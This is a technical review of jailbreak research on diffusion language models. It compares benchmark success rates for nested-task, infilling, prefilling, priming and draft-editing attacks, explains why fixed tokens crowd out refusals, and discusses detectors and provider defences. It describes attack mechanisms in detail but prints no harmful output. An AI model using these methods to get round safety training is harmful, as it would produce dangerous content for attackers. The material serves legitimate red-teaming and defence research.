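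He and colleagues also forced LLaDA-1.5 to fill in its answer strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with autoregressive models fairer. The model can normally fill positions in any order, so they measured their 16 per cent rate under an unusual setting. But the order may not have mattered much, since Wen and colleagues report almost the same rate without mentioning this constraint.

Autoregressive models can also begin to comply and then refuse, so a "Sure" followed by a refusal is not peculiar to diffusion models. Wang and colleagues describe this happening under GCG. It is one reason why keyword scoring, which checked only the start of each answer, gave an average attack success rate 9.8 points higher than scoring by GPT-4.

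### Attacks that fail without a refusal

He and colleagues also tested attacks that need only chat access. Each cell below gives the percentage of JailbreakBench answers with no refusal phrase, then the percentage that GPT-4o judged harmful. The last row shows their own attack, which places the request inside a larger task without rewording it.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
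| None (plain request) | 29 / 15 | 19 / 10 | 2 / 0 |
| PAIR | 66 / 18 | 63 / 16 | 54 / 8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 66 / 12 | 63 / 16 | 24 / 5 |
| ReNeLLM | 97 / 63 | 97 / 64 | 82 / 11 |
| Larger task only | 92 / 86 | 93 / 87 | 78 / 33 |

PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo often prevented refusals. With LLaDA-1.5, PAIR raised the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 19 to 63 per cent, but the share of harmful answers rose only from 10 to 16 per cent. PAIR failed on 84 requests, and at least 47 of the answers to those requests contained no refusal phrase. A process that turns harmful drafts into refusals can't explain those failures. PAIR's rewording may have lost the point of the original request, or the model may have given a vague or irrelevant answer.

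Some attacks drew fewer harmful answers than plain requests did. On HarmBench, LLaDA gave harmful answers to 22 per cent of plain requests but only 8 per cent of those reworded by AutoDAN-Turbo. On JailbreakBench, the rate was 15 per cent for plain requests and 9 per cent with ReNeLLM's rewording alone. A poor fit between the reworded prompts and the model explains this more naturally than filtering, which might cancel an attack's advantage but does not explain why the attack would do worse than the original request.

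He and colleagues also compared the diffusion models with GPT-4o on HarmBench, and the attacks they tested succeeded less often on the diffusion models. They consider this notable because GPT-4o is known for strong safety training. But GPT-4o is also much more capable than an open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A more capable model can follow a long, contrived prompt better and write a more complete harmful answer once it complies, so ability may explain some of the difference.

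Wen and colleagues reached a more modest conclusion after running AIM and PAIR on four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones. They found the diffusion models about as resistant as the autoregressive ones, and sometimes slightly more so. Resistance varied widely among the diffusion models. PAIR succeeded on 43.6 per cent of HarmBench requests with LLaDA, more than double the rate for plain requests, but on only 1.5 per cent with Dream.

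Autoregressive models vary just as widely. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate was 0 per cent for Llama-2, 34 per cent for GPT-4 and 71 per cent for GPT-3.5. AIM failed completely on LLaDA and Dream in Wen and colleagues' tests, but it also failed completely on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It succeeded on 90 per cent of requests with Vicuna. Because both kinds of model vary so much, the comparison depends on which autoregressive models one picks. He and colleagues' result and Wen and colleagues' can therefore both be correct, though Wen and colleagues' conclusion fits the wider evidence better.

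### Harmful requests inside a larger task

The clearest exception to the supposed protection is an attack that He and colleagues call context nesting. The attacker places the harmful request inside a larger structured task and asks the model to complete the whole thing. This requires only chat access and no second model to refine the prompt. On JailbreakBench, the attack succeeded on 86 per cent of requests with LLaDA, 87 per cent with LLaDA-1.5 and 33 per cent with Dream. On HarmBench, the rates were 78, 79 and 14 per cent. The rates for both LLaDA models remained high when He and colleagues changed the answer length and the number of tokens kept at each step.

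They also tried the attack by hand on Gemini Diffusion, Google's closed model, and got harmful output for 5 of 10 requests. Ten requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely (a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 19 to 81 per cent), but the result shows that the weakness extends beyond open research models.

He and colleagues say that nesting escapes the filter. On LLaDA-1.5, the estimated distance to safety stays high throughout denoising, and the product of the α values ends close to 1. In their examples from Gemini Diffusion, the model seems to prioritize finishing the outer task over refusing the request inside it. This is plausible because a refusal would leave the larger task unfinished, so the most probable text may be a completed version, harmful parts included. Denoising moves towards probable text, so it would then help the attack. On this account, denoising strengthens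 whatever answer the model is already likely to give, whether or not that answer is a refusal.

The measurements don't fit this explanation neatly. He and colleagues report that the distance falls steadily under ReNeLLM on LLaDA and Dream, even though ReNeLLM is one of the attacks supposed to escape the filter. With LLaDA, 97 per cent of the final answers contain no refusal phrase, so any fall there must have been slight. But a steady fall alongside a 63 per cent success rate suggests that whether the distance rises or falls is a poor guide to whether an attack will fail.

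Nesting also works on autoregressive models. ReNeLLM is the older attack that works best on LLaDA, and *SQL Injection Jailbreak* reports that it succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of a set of AdvBench requests with five autoregressive models.

Dream's results are harder to explain. In 78 per cent of its answers to nested requests, Dream used no refusal phrases, yet GPT-4o judged only 33 per cent of them harmful. Dream must often have completed the task with material that the judge considered harmless. LLaDA also generates text by masked diffusion, so the gap between the two models probably comes more from their training than from denoising. The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 74 per cent success rate for ReNeLLM on Dream, using Llama-Guard-4 as the judge, while the other two papers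 report 11 or 12 per cent.

### Whether the attacks are simply badly fitted

GCG chooses between candidate strings by scoring how probable each one makes the target answer. With a masked diffusion model, that score is a noisy estimate, a problem that also hampered preference training on LLaDA. An attack can fail either because the model resists it or because the noise keeps the attacker from telling which candidates are good.

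Neyroud and Corley (2026) saw this on LLaDA's base model in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*. The scores varied erratically from one candidate to the next. In one set of ten prompts, the only one that produced a harmful answer had the third-worst score, so a search that followed the scores would have discarded it. Adding a suffix rarely worked, and small changes to the request itself did better. Because their computing budget was small, they ran at most 60 rounds of suffix search instead of the usual 500, so we can infer little about LLaDA's robustness from the low success rate. The misleading scores are better evidence that the method suits LLaDA poorly.

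Yamabe and Sakuma tested the explanation more directly by changing what GCG maximises. One version used the noisy estimate, and the other used only the network's prediction at the first denoising step, which takes little compute and involves no random masking. Both versions need access to the weights. The figures are the percentage of JailbreakBench requests for which GPT-4o judged the answer harmful.

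| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| GCG with noisy estimate | 20.0 | 12.5 | 85.3 |
| GCG with first-step prediction | 58.0 | 49.5 | 92.7 |

The better-suited version succeeded about four times as often on LLaDA-1.5 and nearly three times as often on LLaDA, and it cut the time per request from more than four hours to about twelve minutes. Both versions attacked the same models with the same denoising process, so most of the models' apparent resistance to GCG came from the attack's poor choice of target. The noisy version's 12.5 per cent success rate on LLaDA-1.5 is close to the 16 per cent that led He and colleagues to propose a filter.

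Poorly chosen attacks can make autoregressive models look safe too. GCG succeeded on only 3 per cent of JailbreakBench requests against Llama-2, but an attack that combined a hand-tuned prompt with random search succeeded on 90 per cent. *JailbreakBench* therefore treats the success rate of an attack that has not been adapted to a defence as only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Results from attacks that have not been adapted to a new architecture should be read the same way.

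Gan and colleagues found a similar jump after adapting an older attack to infilling. AutoDAN, which searches automatically for a jailbreak prompt, succeeded on 11.5 per cent of HarmBench requests with LLaDA, 6.5 per cent with Dream and 0.8 per cent with MMaDA. The adapted version reached 76.0, 76.5 and 61.3 per cent. (Their figures for GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM on LLaDA match Wen and colleagues' exactly, so they should not count as independent confirmation.) The comparison is less clean than Yamabe and Sakuma's, because the adapted attack gives the model fragments of an answer that another model wrote. The fragments make the task easier, and the attacker has to fix part of the answer, as in Wen and colleagues' infilling attack. Even so, the low rates for AutoDAN's original prompts don't show that these models are unable or unwilling to produce harmful text.

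Zhang and colleagues also attribute the failures to differences in architecture, and report a 97 per cent success rate for an attack they designed for diffusion models. According to He and colleagues, this attack works by altering the model's intermediate predictions, so the attacker has to control the sampling. The result is therefore less relevant to a hosted model that people can reach only through chat.

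A poor fit between attack and model explains the GCG results on LLaDA better than filtering does, and also explains why some reworded requests succeed less often than plain ones. But it doesn't explain every result. Yamabe and Sakuma did not test Dream, which resists most attacks that need only chat access, and even their improved version of GCG failed on about half the requests with LLaDA-1.5. Denoising may still provide some protection, though none of these experiments isolates its effect.

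DiffusionGemma would allow a cleaner test, because the same weights can generate text by diffusion or from left to right. Researchers could run attacks suited to each mode on the same requests and vary the number of denoising steps. If denoising filters out harm, the attacks should succeed less often in diffusion mode, and less often still as the number of steps rises.

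## What happens when the user fixes part of the answer

Most of the attacks in the previous section change the request and let the model write the whole answer. With infilling, the user writes part of the answer too. People use this to complete forms and to edit documents or code. It also gets around refusals, because a model that has learned to refuse in its opening words can't do so if the user has already written them.

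### Why the refusal has nowhere to go

Let F be the positions the user has filled, y_F the words in them, and M the positions still blank. The sampler never changes y_F, so the model chooses only the words for the blanks, from the distribution

p(y_M | c, y_F)

where c is the request. Wen and colleagues write the probability of the whole answer as

P(y | c, y_F) = ∏_(i∈M) P(yᵢ | c, y_F) · ∏_(i∈F) δᵢ

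Here δᵢ is 1 if position i holds the word the user put there and 0 otherwise. The first product treats all the blanks as filled at once, but over several denoising steps, each prediction also depends on the blanks already filled. Any answer that changes a fixed word has probability zero, including every refusal that would have started in a position the user has fixed.

As a harmless example, suppose a model has learned to meet every request for a weather forecast with "Sorry, I can't predict the weather." A user asks about tomorrow and supplies this answer to complete:

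Tomorrow will be ▢ with a high of ▢ degrees.

Each gap in the form holds one token, which is enough for "Sunny" or "21" but not for the refusal LLaDA learned. With a longer first gap, it could write "impossible to predict", but nothing in its training makes that likely. Example refusals usually refuse from the first word to the last. When LLaDA trained on such examples with some tokens masked, the visible tokens were always parts of a refusal, so it had no practice at completing a half-written forecast with a refusal.

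Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the model refuses 99 per cent of forecast requests when it writes the whole answer. Suppose also that the form's fixed words would appear in one in ten of its forecasts, but in only one in 100,000 of its refusals. Once those words are in place, the odds of a forecast against a refusal are

(0.01 × 0.1) : (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 100 : 1

The refusal rate drops from 99 per cent to about 1 per cent with no change to the weights. A real network only approximates this calculation, but it shows why a strong tendency to refuse may offer little protection. The tendency applies across all possible answers, and the words the user fixes rule out nearly all the refusals among them.

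Measurements on LLaDA fit this account. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared the instruction-tuned LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 with the base model on harmful answers to 150 requests. They revealed each answer one token at a time, from left to right, in order of confidence or at random, and measured how much the models' predictions for the next token differed. In all three orders, the difference was large for the first few tokens and then shrank quickly. LLaDA's safety training is therefore concentrated at the start of the denoising process, wherever the first tokens are, rather than at the start of the text as in an autoregressive model. If the user supplies part of the answer, the model starts past that stage. The comparison can't separate refusal training from the rest of instruction tuning, though, since the base model had neither.

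### Prefilling, and text on both sides of a gap

*J-Anchor* (2026) defines prefilling as the special case where F contains positions 1 to k and M contains every later position. Both attacks put text where a refusal normally goes and rely on the model's tendency to produce text that fits what is already there.

Prefilling seems to work even when the model's internal activations still indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier reading an autoregressive model's activations could still recognise a harmful answer after 2,500 prefilled tokens, although this information didn't lead the model to refuse.

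A prefilled autoregressive model can still write a sentence of apology and stop, because nothing after the prefill is fixed. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to do this. In infilling, the text on both sides of the gap is fixed, so the model can't end the answer early, and an apology in the gap would clash with the words that follow it. Those words also narrow down what belongs in the gap, which is information an ordinary autoregressive model can't use.

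Jeung and colleagues ran both attacks on the same three diffusion models, using Wen and colleagues' method for infilling. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain request | Prefilling | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Dream | 0.2 | 64.0 | 84.4 |

Fixing only the opening (prefilling) produced most of the increase, so much of the weakness is already known from autoregressive models. Infilling added another 13 to 20 percentage points, but these can't all be credited to the text after the gap, because the two attacks also supply different words. The two weaknesses do respond differently to training. After further preference training, prefilling succeeded on only 9.0 per cent of requests with LLaDA and 12.7 per cent with Dream, while infilling still succeeded on 45.0 and 68.1 per cent.

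### How well the attack works

Wen and colleagues first described the infilling attack in July 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested four diffusion models on JailbreakBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's evaluator scores answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The attack uses no disguise or role-play in the request and relies entirely on the fixed text in the answer.

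The table compares infilling with whichever of four earlier attacks (GCG, AIM, PAIR and ReNeLLM) did best on each model. Scores on the first two benchmarks are the percentage of answers an evaluator judged harmful. Ranges cover two variants of the infilling attack.

| Model | JailbreakBench, earlier | JailbreakBench, infilling | HarmBench, earlier | HarmBench, infilling | StrongREJECT, earlier | StrongREJECT, infilling |
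|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 80 | 81 | 43.6 | 55.5–60.0 | 57.4 | 60.8–62.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 76 | 79–82 | 41.4 | 56.8–58.8 | 60.5 | 61.8–63.3 |
| Dream | 11.5 | 88–90 | 6.7 | 57.5–60.5 | 14.5 | 49.8–52.2 |
| MMaDA | 42 | 79–81 | 40.0 | 46.8–47.3 | 29.4 | 43.0–47.6 |

The best-known result is for Dream on JailbreakBench, where infilling raised the attack success rate from 11.5 to 90 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as "78.5%", meaning percentage points.) LLaDA's rate on the same benchmark barely changed, because ReNeLLM already succeeded on 80 per cent of requests. Infilling therefore matters most for Dream, which had resisted the other attacks.

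The size of Dream's jump depends on the judge. When Gan and colleagues used Llama-Guard-4, Wen and colleagues' infilling attack scored 74 per cent on Dream, the same as ReNeLLM. That result looks like the outlier, because infilling scored far higher than ReNeLLM on Dream with both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's evaluator, and He and colleagues also found a low rate for ReNeLLM, as Wen and colleagues had. Still, the 78.5-point jump is better read as one judge's estimate than as a stable property of the model.

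Refusals almost vanished under infilling. On HarmBench, 96 to 99 per cent of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the evaluator rated only 47 to 61 per cent harmful. Many of the rest must have filled the gaps with something vague, wrong or harmless. This fits the explanation above, since fixed text can leave no room for a refusal but can't supply knowledge or skill the model lacks.

A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests did not predict a low rate under infilling. Dream gave no harmful answers to JailbreakBench's plain requests but had the highest rate under infilling. Reinforcement learning made DiffuCoder safer on plain requests, but its rate under infilling rose from 69 to 76 per cent.

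Wen and colleagues also tested the two parts of the attack separately on LLaDA. It succeeded on 16.8 per cent of HarmBench requests with the blanks but no fixed text among them, and on 14.0 per cent with the fixed text but no blanks. Both figures are slightly below the 17.7 per cent for plain requests, while the combination reached 55.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the fixed words have to be part of the answer the model is completing, and do little as additional text in the prompt.

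Two attacks from 2026 build on this weakness. Gan and colleagues adapted older autoregressive attacks and beat Wen and colleagues' method by 14 to 18 points on HarmBench across the same four models. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that learns from earlier attempts, and reports an average success rate of 79.3 per cent over five models and three benchmarks.

### The effect of length

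The number of blanks also affects what a masked diffusion model writes. LLaDA-1.5 refused a sensitive question when it had few blanks to fill, but not when it had many. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention to the later positions influences the earlier ones. Another possibility is that stock refusals are short, so the model associates a long row of blanks with a full answer. This example involves only one question, so it can't show which explanation is right.

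They then varied the number of blanks in each gap across all four models. Gaps of about ten tokens limited the attack's success, presumably because they left little room for harmful detail. At fifty tokens, success often fell again as the models padded the space with irrelevant or meaningless text. Short gaps reduce harm for a different reason from short answers. LLaDA-1.5 had room to refuse in a short answer with nothing fixed, and did so, but a short gap may have left it too little room for either a refusal or a useful harmful answer.

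### Whether parallel generation prevents intervention

Wen and colleagues give two reasons why the attack succeeds. First, the model fits its predictions to the text on both sides of each gap, an explanation the experiments support. Second, the model fills the blanks in parallel. They argue that an autoregressive system can reject a harmful continuation as it appears, while parallel generation removes the opportunity to intervene.

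That second claim is too strong. Diffusion models normally work in steps, and after each step the software has a draft it can inspect. Wen and colleagues ran their comparison attacks with 32 steps, which gives 31 drafts before the final answer. A monitor could stop the process at any of these drafts or check the finished text before the user receives it.

The drafts might also help a monitor detect unsafe answers. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked LLaDA's predictions during ordinary generation and looked for refusal words among the leading candidates. These words appeared at some point in 98 per cent of the runs that ended in an unsafe answer and in all the runs that ended safely. The main difference was that they lasted much longer in the safe runs. A monitor that only checked whether a refusal word had appeared would therefore be nearly useless, but one that measured how long refusal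 words lasted might work. These runs had no fixed text in the answer, so the signal could be weaker under infilling. Jeung and colleagues show that training can create a clearer signal, by teaching the model to predict an end-of-text marker wherever harmful content would go.

A narrower version of the claim is true. Tokens chosen in the same step can't affect one another, so a whole harmful phrase can appear at once, before its first word can affect any prediction. LLaDA can't remove the phrase afterwards, although the surrounding software can discard the answer.

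Parallel generation is unlikely to be the main cause. LLaDA also fills blanks in parallel when it answers plain requests, and it refused all 100 of JailbreakBench's in Wen and colleagues' test. When they removed the fixed text, the attack's success rate fell to 16.8 per cent, even though the model was still generating in parallel. Making the model fill the same gaps one token at a time would test the claim directly. If the attack still worked, the fixed text would be enough to explain it.

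### Who can fix part of an answer

All these attacks require the user to control some of the text on the model's side of the conversation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats prefilling as a separate threat model from ordinary jailbreaks for this reason, and the same distinction applies to infilling. Ma and colleagues call their attack "black-box" because it needs only text in and text out, but the system must also treat blanks in the input as places to fill in, which an ordinary chat window may not allow.

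The assumption always holds for models with open weights. Anyone who runs LLaDA, Dream or MMaDA can put fixed words anywhere in the answer, and no provider checks them. DiffusionGemma is also open, but the block-by-block design that the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes would restrict the attack. Fixed words in a later block couldn't influence the current one, and a user would have to modify the standard sampler to hold words in place within a block.

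Hosted editing tools give users less control. Wen and colleagues noted that closed diffusion models did not let the public insert mask tokens, but expected providers to offer some form of infilling because it is one of the technology's main attractions. Inception Labs now does so for code with Mercury Edit 2, which takes the code before and after the cursor and returns what belongs between them, through an interface separate from chat. That allows one gap with fixed text on each side. When Wen and colleagues limited their attack on LLaDA to a single gap, its success rate on HarmBench fell to 31.5 per cent, from 55.5 per cent when they divided the same number of blanks among several gaps. The lower rate was still well above that for plain requests. These results can't be used to predict how Mercury Edit 2 would respond, since it is a different model built for a narrower task.

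In a chat service, the user writes the request and the model writes the whole answer. If the service treats mask symbols in a message as ordinary text, users can't use infilling. The nearest substitute is the nested tasks described earlier, which usually worked on LLaDA through chat access alone. Blocking infilling therefore prevents one kind of attack but doesn't make such a model safe.

Providers of autoregressive models have already faced this choice. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once described prefilling as useful for setting formats and skipping preambles. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 now says that prefilling returns an error, as it did with Fable 5. A diffusion provider could block infilling in the same way, but would lose more, because these models are especially good at editing the middle of a text.

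A provider that still lets users fix part of the answer could check the request separately. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefilling in small autoregressive models, recommends a safety classifier that reads only the prompt, since nothing fixed in the answer can affect it. This should also work against Wen and colleagues' attack, which leaves the harmful request visible. It would help less in an editor, where there may be no separate request and only the text around the gap to show the user's purpose.

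## Tokens fixed early in parallel generation

With infilling, the user fixes part of the answer before the model starts. The sampler also fixes tokens as it works, and later steps treat those tokens just like text the user supplied. A few tokens fixed early can therefore steer the rest of the answer, even when the user supplies only the request.

### Predicted tokens and kept tokens

*Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the common rule, which is to keep the most confident predictions, up to a set number per step. Some samplers choose at random instead. Under either rule, the sampler remasks only new predictions, never tokens it kept earlier, so keeping a token is often called committing to it.

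The two invented runs below show why this matters. They use the weather model from the previous section, whose stock refusal is "Sorry, I can't predict the weather". The answer has six positions, and the sampler keeps two tokens per step.

| Step | Refusal: predictions | Refusal: draft afterwards | Failed refusal: predictions | Failed refusal: draft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure, I, can't, predict, the, weather | ▢ I can't ▢ ▢ ▢ | Sure, I, can't, predict, the, weather | Sure ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ weather |
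| 2 | Sorry, predict, the, weather | Sorry I can't ▢ ▢ weather | expect, mild, and, dry | Sure expect ▢ ▢ dry weather |
| 3 | predict, the | Sorry I can't predict the weather | mild, and | Sure expect mild and dry weather |

Both runs start from the same six predictions. In the refusal, the sampler remasks "Sure", and the words "I can't" then make "Sorry" the likely opening. In the failed refusal, the sampler keeps "Sure", and the next predictions fit that word. Even if the network now gave "Sorry" a higher probability in the first position, the sampler would keep "Sure", because that position is no longer masked.

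Fixing tokens early usually helps safety, because safety-trained models settle on a refusal quickly. Singh (2026) found in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that after 16 of 64 steps, LLaDA had already fixed an average of 8.5 refusal tokens and Dream had fixed 3.1. The rest of the answer then has to fit a refusal.

### The priming vulnerability

Yamabe and Sakuma measured what happens when the early tokens come from a harmful answer instead. They used 128 positions and 128 steps, so the sampler kept about one token per step, chosen at random. At a chosen step, they replaced the diffusion model's draft with a harmful answer written by a model without safety training. They remasked most of that answer, leaving about as many tokens as the step number, and let the diffusion model finish. This attack requires control of the sampling, and they describe the attacker as hypothetical. The figures are the percentage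 of JailbreakBench requests for which GPT-4o judged the finished answer harmful, averaged over three runs.

| Step of the swap | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 94.7 |
| 16 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 98.3 |
| 32 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.0 |

Tokens that endorse or advance a harmful request, once they appear partway through denoising, tend to make the rest of the answer harmful too. The paper calls this the priming vulnerability. A single such token out of 128 raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 17.3 per cent. The paper also gives a first-step figure of 21 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. MMaDA adds little evidence because it answered most of the requests even without these tokens.

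A later swap leaves more harmful tokens in the draft, leaves fewer blanks to fill, and erases any refusal tokens the model had kept, so the step number combines several effects. The experiment therefore shows how much harmful text it takes to outweigh refusal training, but not how late a model can recover from its own mistake. In the last row, a quarter of the finished answer is inserted text, which could itself influence the judge. This is hardly a concern for the swap at step 1, after which the model wrote 127 of the 128 tokens.

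To find out why the tokens have this effect, Yamabe and Sakuma placed single words in the middle of an otherwise blank answer and measured the probability of a refusal phrase. Words that suggest the answer is under way lowered it sharply. Some unrelated words, such as "mountain", also lowered it, while words naming the harmful subject had no consistent effect. Refusals often name the harmful subject but rarely contain words like "mountain", so the effect seems to depend on how unusual a word is in a refusal rather than how harmful it is. Fixed words work the same way in infilling.

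A low probability of refusal at one step does not rule out a refusal later. With four harmful tokens in the draft, the probability of a refusal phrase fell close to zero, yet about 69 per cent of LLaDA's finished answers contained one. Some of those answers were still harmful. After a swap at step 16, GPT-4o judged 88.7 per cent of answers harmful, but only 62 per cent had no refusal phrase, so at least a quarter of all answers contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content.

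### How priming helps optimisation attacks

On a masked diffusion model, GCG can only estimate how probable each candidate string makes the target answer, because the exact probability depends on every order in which the sampler might keep the tokens, and there are too many orders to add up. Yamabe and Sakuma avoid this problem by looking only at the first step, when every position is masked and there is nothing to average over.

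Let r be the target answer and c the request, and let π(r | c, blank) be the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the tokens of r at the first step. Suppose that having part of r in place never makes the remaining tokens of r less probable. If the sampler keeps one token at a time, the probability of reaching r in any given order is a product with one factor per token, and each factor is at least as large as it was at the first step. The same must then be true of the average over all orders:

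log p(r | c) ≥ log π(r | c, blank)

An attacker who raises the right-hand side therefore raises the lower bound on the left-hand side. In their printed bound, Yamabe and Sakuma divide the right-hand side by the number of steps, T, which cannot be correct in general. If an answer has two tokens, each with probability ½ whatever the draft contains, its probability is ¼, but with two steps their version would require at least ½. This error doesn't affect the attack, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which string scores best.

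The assumption is reasonable for ordinary text. In tests on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA, the target answer became more probable as more of its tokens were filled in, though Yamabe and Sakuma accept that the assumption could fail for odd strings such as one word repeated many times. Priming makes the bound a useful target for an attack, even though a bound this loose normally would not be. If the first step produces tokens the attacker wants, the ones that are kept influence the rest of the answer. That would explain why the first-step version of GCG did so much better on LLaDA than the version using the noisy estimate. The attacker still needs the model's weights to run the search, but does not have to interfere with sampling.

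### Changing the draft directly

Singh's attack exploits the fact that the model does not revise tokens it has kept. The attacker waits until the model has begun to refuse, then replaces the refusal with compliant text. To do this, the attacker must be able to edit the draft during denoising. The attack succeeded on 74 to 82 per cent of 159 HarmBench requests with LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

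On LLaDA, reopening the refusal without putting anything in its place succeeded on only 4.4 per cent of requests, because the model refused again in almost the same words. Inserting the compliant text while leaving the rest of the refusal in place succeeded on 5.7 per cent, and doing both succeeded on 76.1 per cent. Either the request itself or the refusal tokens already in the draft can therefore be enough to restore the refusal. In the April 2026 preprint, Singh called the permanence of kept tokens the "single load-bearing assumption" of safety training in these models. The 4.4 per cent result counts against that, and in the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Singh wrote only that safety "relies heavily" on permanence.

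The attack also resembles ordinary prefilling more than its mechanism suggests. When Singh gave the autoregressive Llama-3.1-8B the same compliant text as the opening of its answer, the success rate was 72.3 per cent. The diffusion model's answers did receive the most harmful rating more often, in over 60 per cent of cases compared with 44 per cent for Llama. In a smaller test of LLaDA on 50 requests, the success rate fell from 94 per cent for answers of 64 positions to 52 per cent for answers of 512, although refusals stayed rare. The inserted text apparently still prevented refusals but could not make the model follow the request throughout a long answer.

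The 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which altered the predictions between steps, had already steered several parts of an answer at once. According to He and colleagues, the attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker needs access to the model's internal workings. Its reported success rate was 97 per cent, but later tests on LLaDA found much lower rates. Yamabe and Sakuma measured 67.3 per cent on JailbreakBench, and *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports 58.7 per cent on HarmBench. The 97 per cent figure is best read as the attack's best case. Zhang and colleagues also found that diffusion models produced harmful text about twice as fast as autoregressive models of the same size, which would matter to anyone generating it in bulk.

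People who run open models can edit drafts freely. Singh argues that hosted services may be exposed too, because Inception's Mercury 2 can stream its intermediate drafts to the user. But streaming a draft does not by itself let the user change it, and Singh did not attack Mercury.

### The energy-landscape account

The attacks so far tamper with the draft at different times and places. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to describe them all in one framework. They picture safe and harmful answers as two basins separated by a barrier. Safety training places a harmful request in the safe basin, and a jailbreak has to either disguise where the request starts or push the draft over the barrier.

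"Energy" here is a name for log-odds. For a request c and a draft d, the energy gap is

ΔE = log [ P(final answer safe | c, d) / P(final answer harmful | c, d) ]

The measure is positive when a safe answer is more likely than a harmful one, negative when it is less likely, and zero at the barrier. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, because that would require adding up every possible answer, so Bach and colleagues estimate the measure from 36 words typical of refusals and 32 typical of compliance. At each blank, they divide the total probability of the refusal words by that of the compliance words and take the logarithm, then add up the results for all the blanks. If the network gives refusal words 12 per cent and compliance words 3 per cent, that blank contributes log 4, or about 1.4.

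They measure three things:

- The initial balance compares refusal words with compliance words before the sampler has kept anything. It was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.
- The drift is how quickly the network's predictions as a whole move away from the initial ones during the first half of denoising.
- The balance shift is how quickly ΔE changes during the first quarter.

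The drift and the balance shift stand in for what they call kinetic energy, roughly the squared speed at which the predictions change. Bach and colleagues prove that moving a draft from ΔE = +δ to ΔE = −δ between times t₁ and t₂ takes kinetic energy of at least

4δ² / ((t₂ − t₁) · m · G²)

where m is the largest number of blanks during the crossing and G limits how strongly ΔE responds to a change in the predictions. Doubling δ therefore quadruples the minimum, and crossing in half the time doubles it. The theory predicts that an attack which hides its intent at the start will show up later as unusually fast change.

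The test results mostly agree. Each figure below is the probability that a signal ranks a random attack above a random harmless request. A figure of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one well below 0.5 means the signal tends to rank harmless requests above attacks.

| Model | Request or attack | Initial balance | Drift | Balance shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Plain harmful request | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
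| LLaDA | Zhang and colleagues' attack | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| LLaDA | Infilling | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| LLaDA | Harmful tokens at step 8 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Dream | Plain harmful request | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Dream | Zhang and colleagues' attack | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Dream | Infilling | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Dream | Harmful tokens at step 8 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

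The initial balance identifies plain harmful requests well but fails when the attacker has put text in the answer before generation starts. The other two signals catch most of what it misses, though which one works depends on the model.

Bach and colleagues also say that the three signals cover every possible attack by construction. I think that is too strong, because the theorem applies only to a draft that starts on the safe side of the barrier. Infilling attacks start near the barrier, and an attack that started beyond it would not have to cross it. The initial balance would not catch such an attack either, because the detector looks for an unusually strong tendency to refuse, and this draft would have an unusually weak one. The good results for infilling therefore don't guarantee that the signals would catch attacks that weren't tested. Bach and colleagues varied the strength and timing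 of known attacks and found none that escaped detection and still produced harmful text, but they left attacks optimised against the detector to future work. The word lists are also specific to English, and the initial balance worked less well on Chinese requests until they made new lists.

### Does denoising correct harmful text or lock it in?

He and colleagues saw compliant fragments turn into refusals during denoising, and proposed that each step filters out some of the harm. Yamabe and Sakuma found that a few harmful tokens could lead to a harmful answer. Both findings can be true because the model can change its prediction for a position only until it keeps a token there. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model chose every token itself, so a "Sure" that it had predicted but not yet kept could disappear. Yamabe and Sakuma inserted the harmful tokens into the draft as kept tokens.

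The samplers differed too. All four experiments below used answers of 128 tokens.

| Experiment | Which predictions the sampler keeps | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, GCG on LLaDA-1.5 | The leftmost ones | 32 | Compliant fragments often gave way to refusals |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | Random ones | 128 | LLaDA usually recovered from one harmful token, rarely from 16 |
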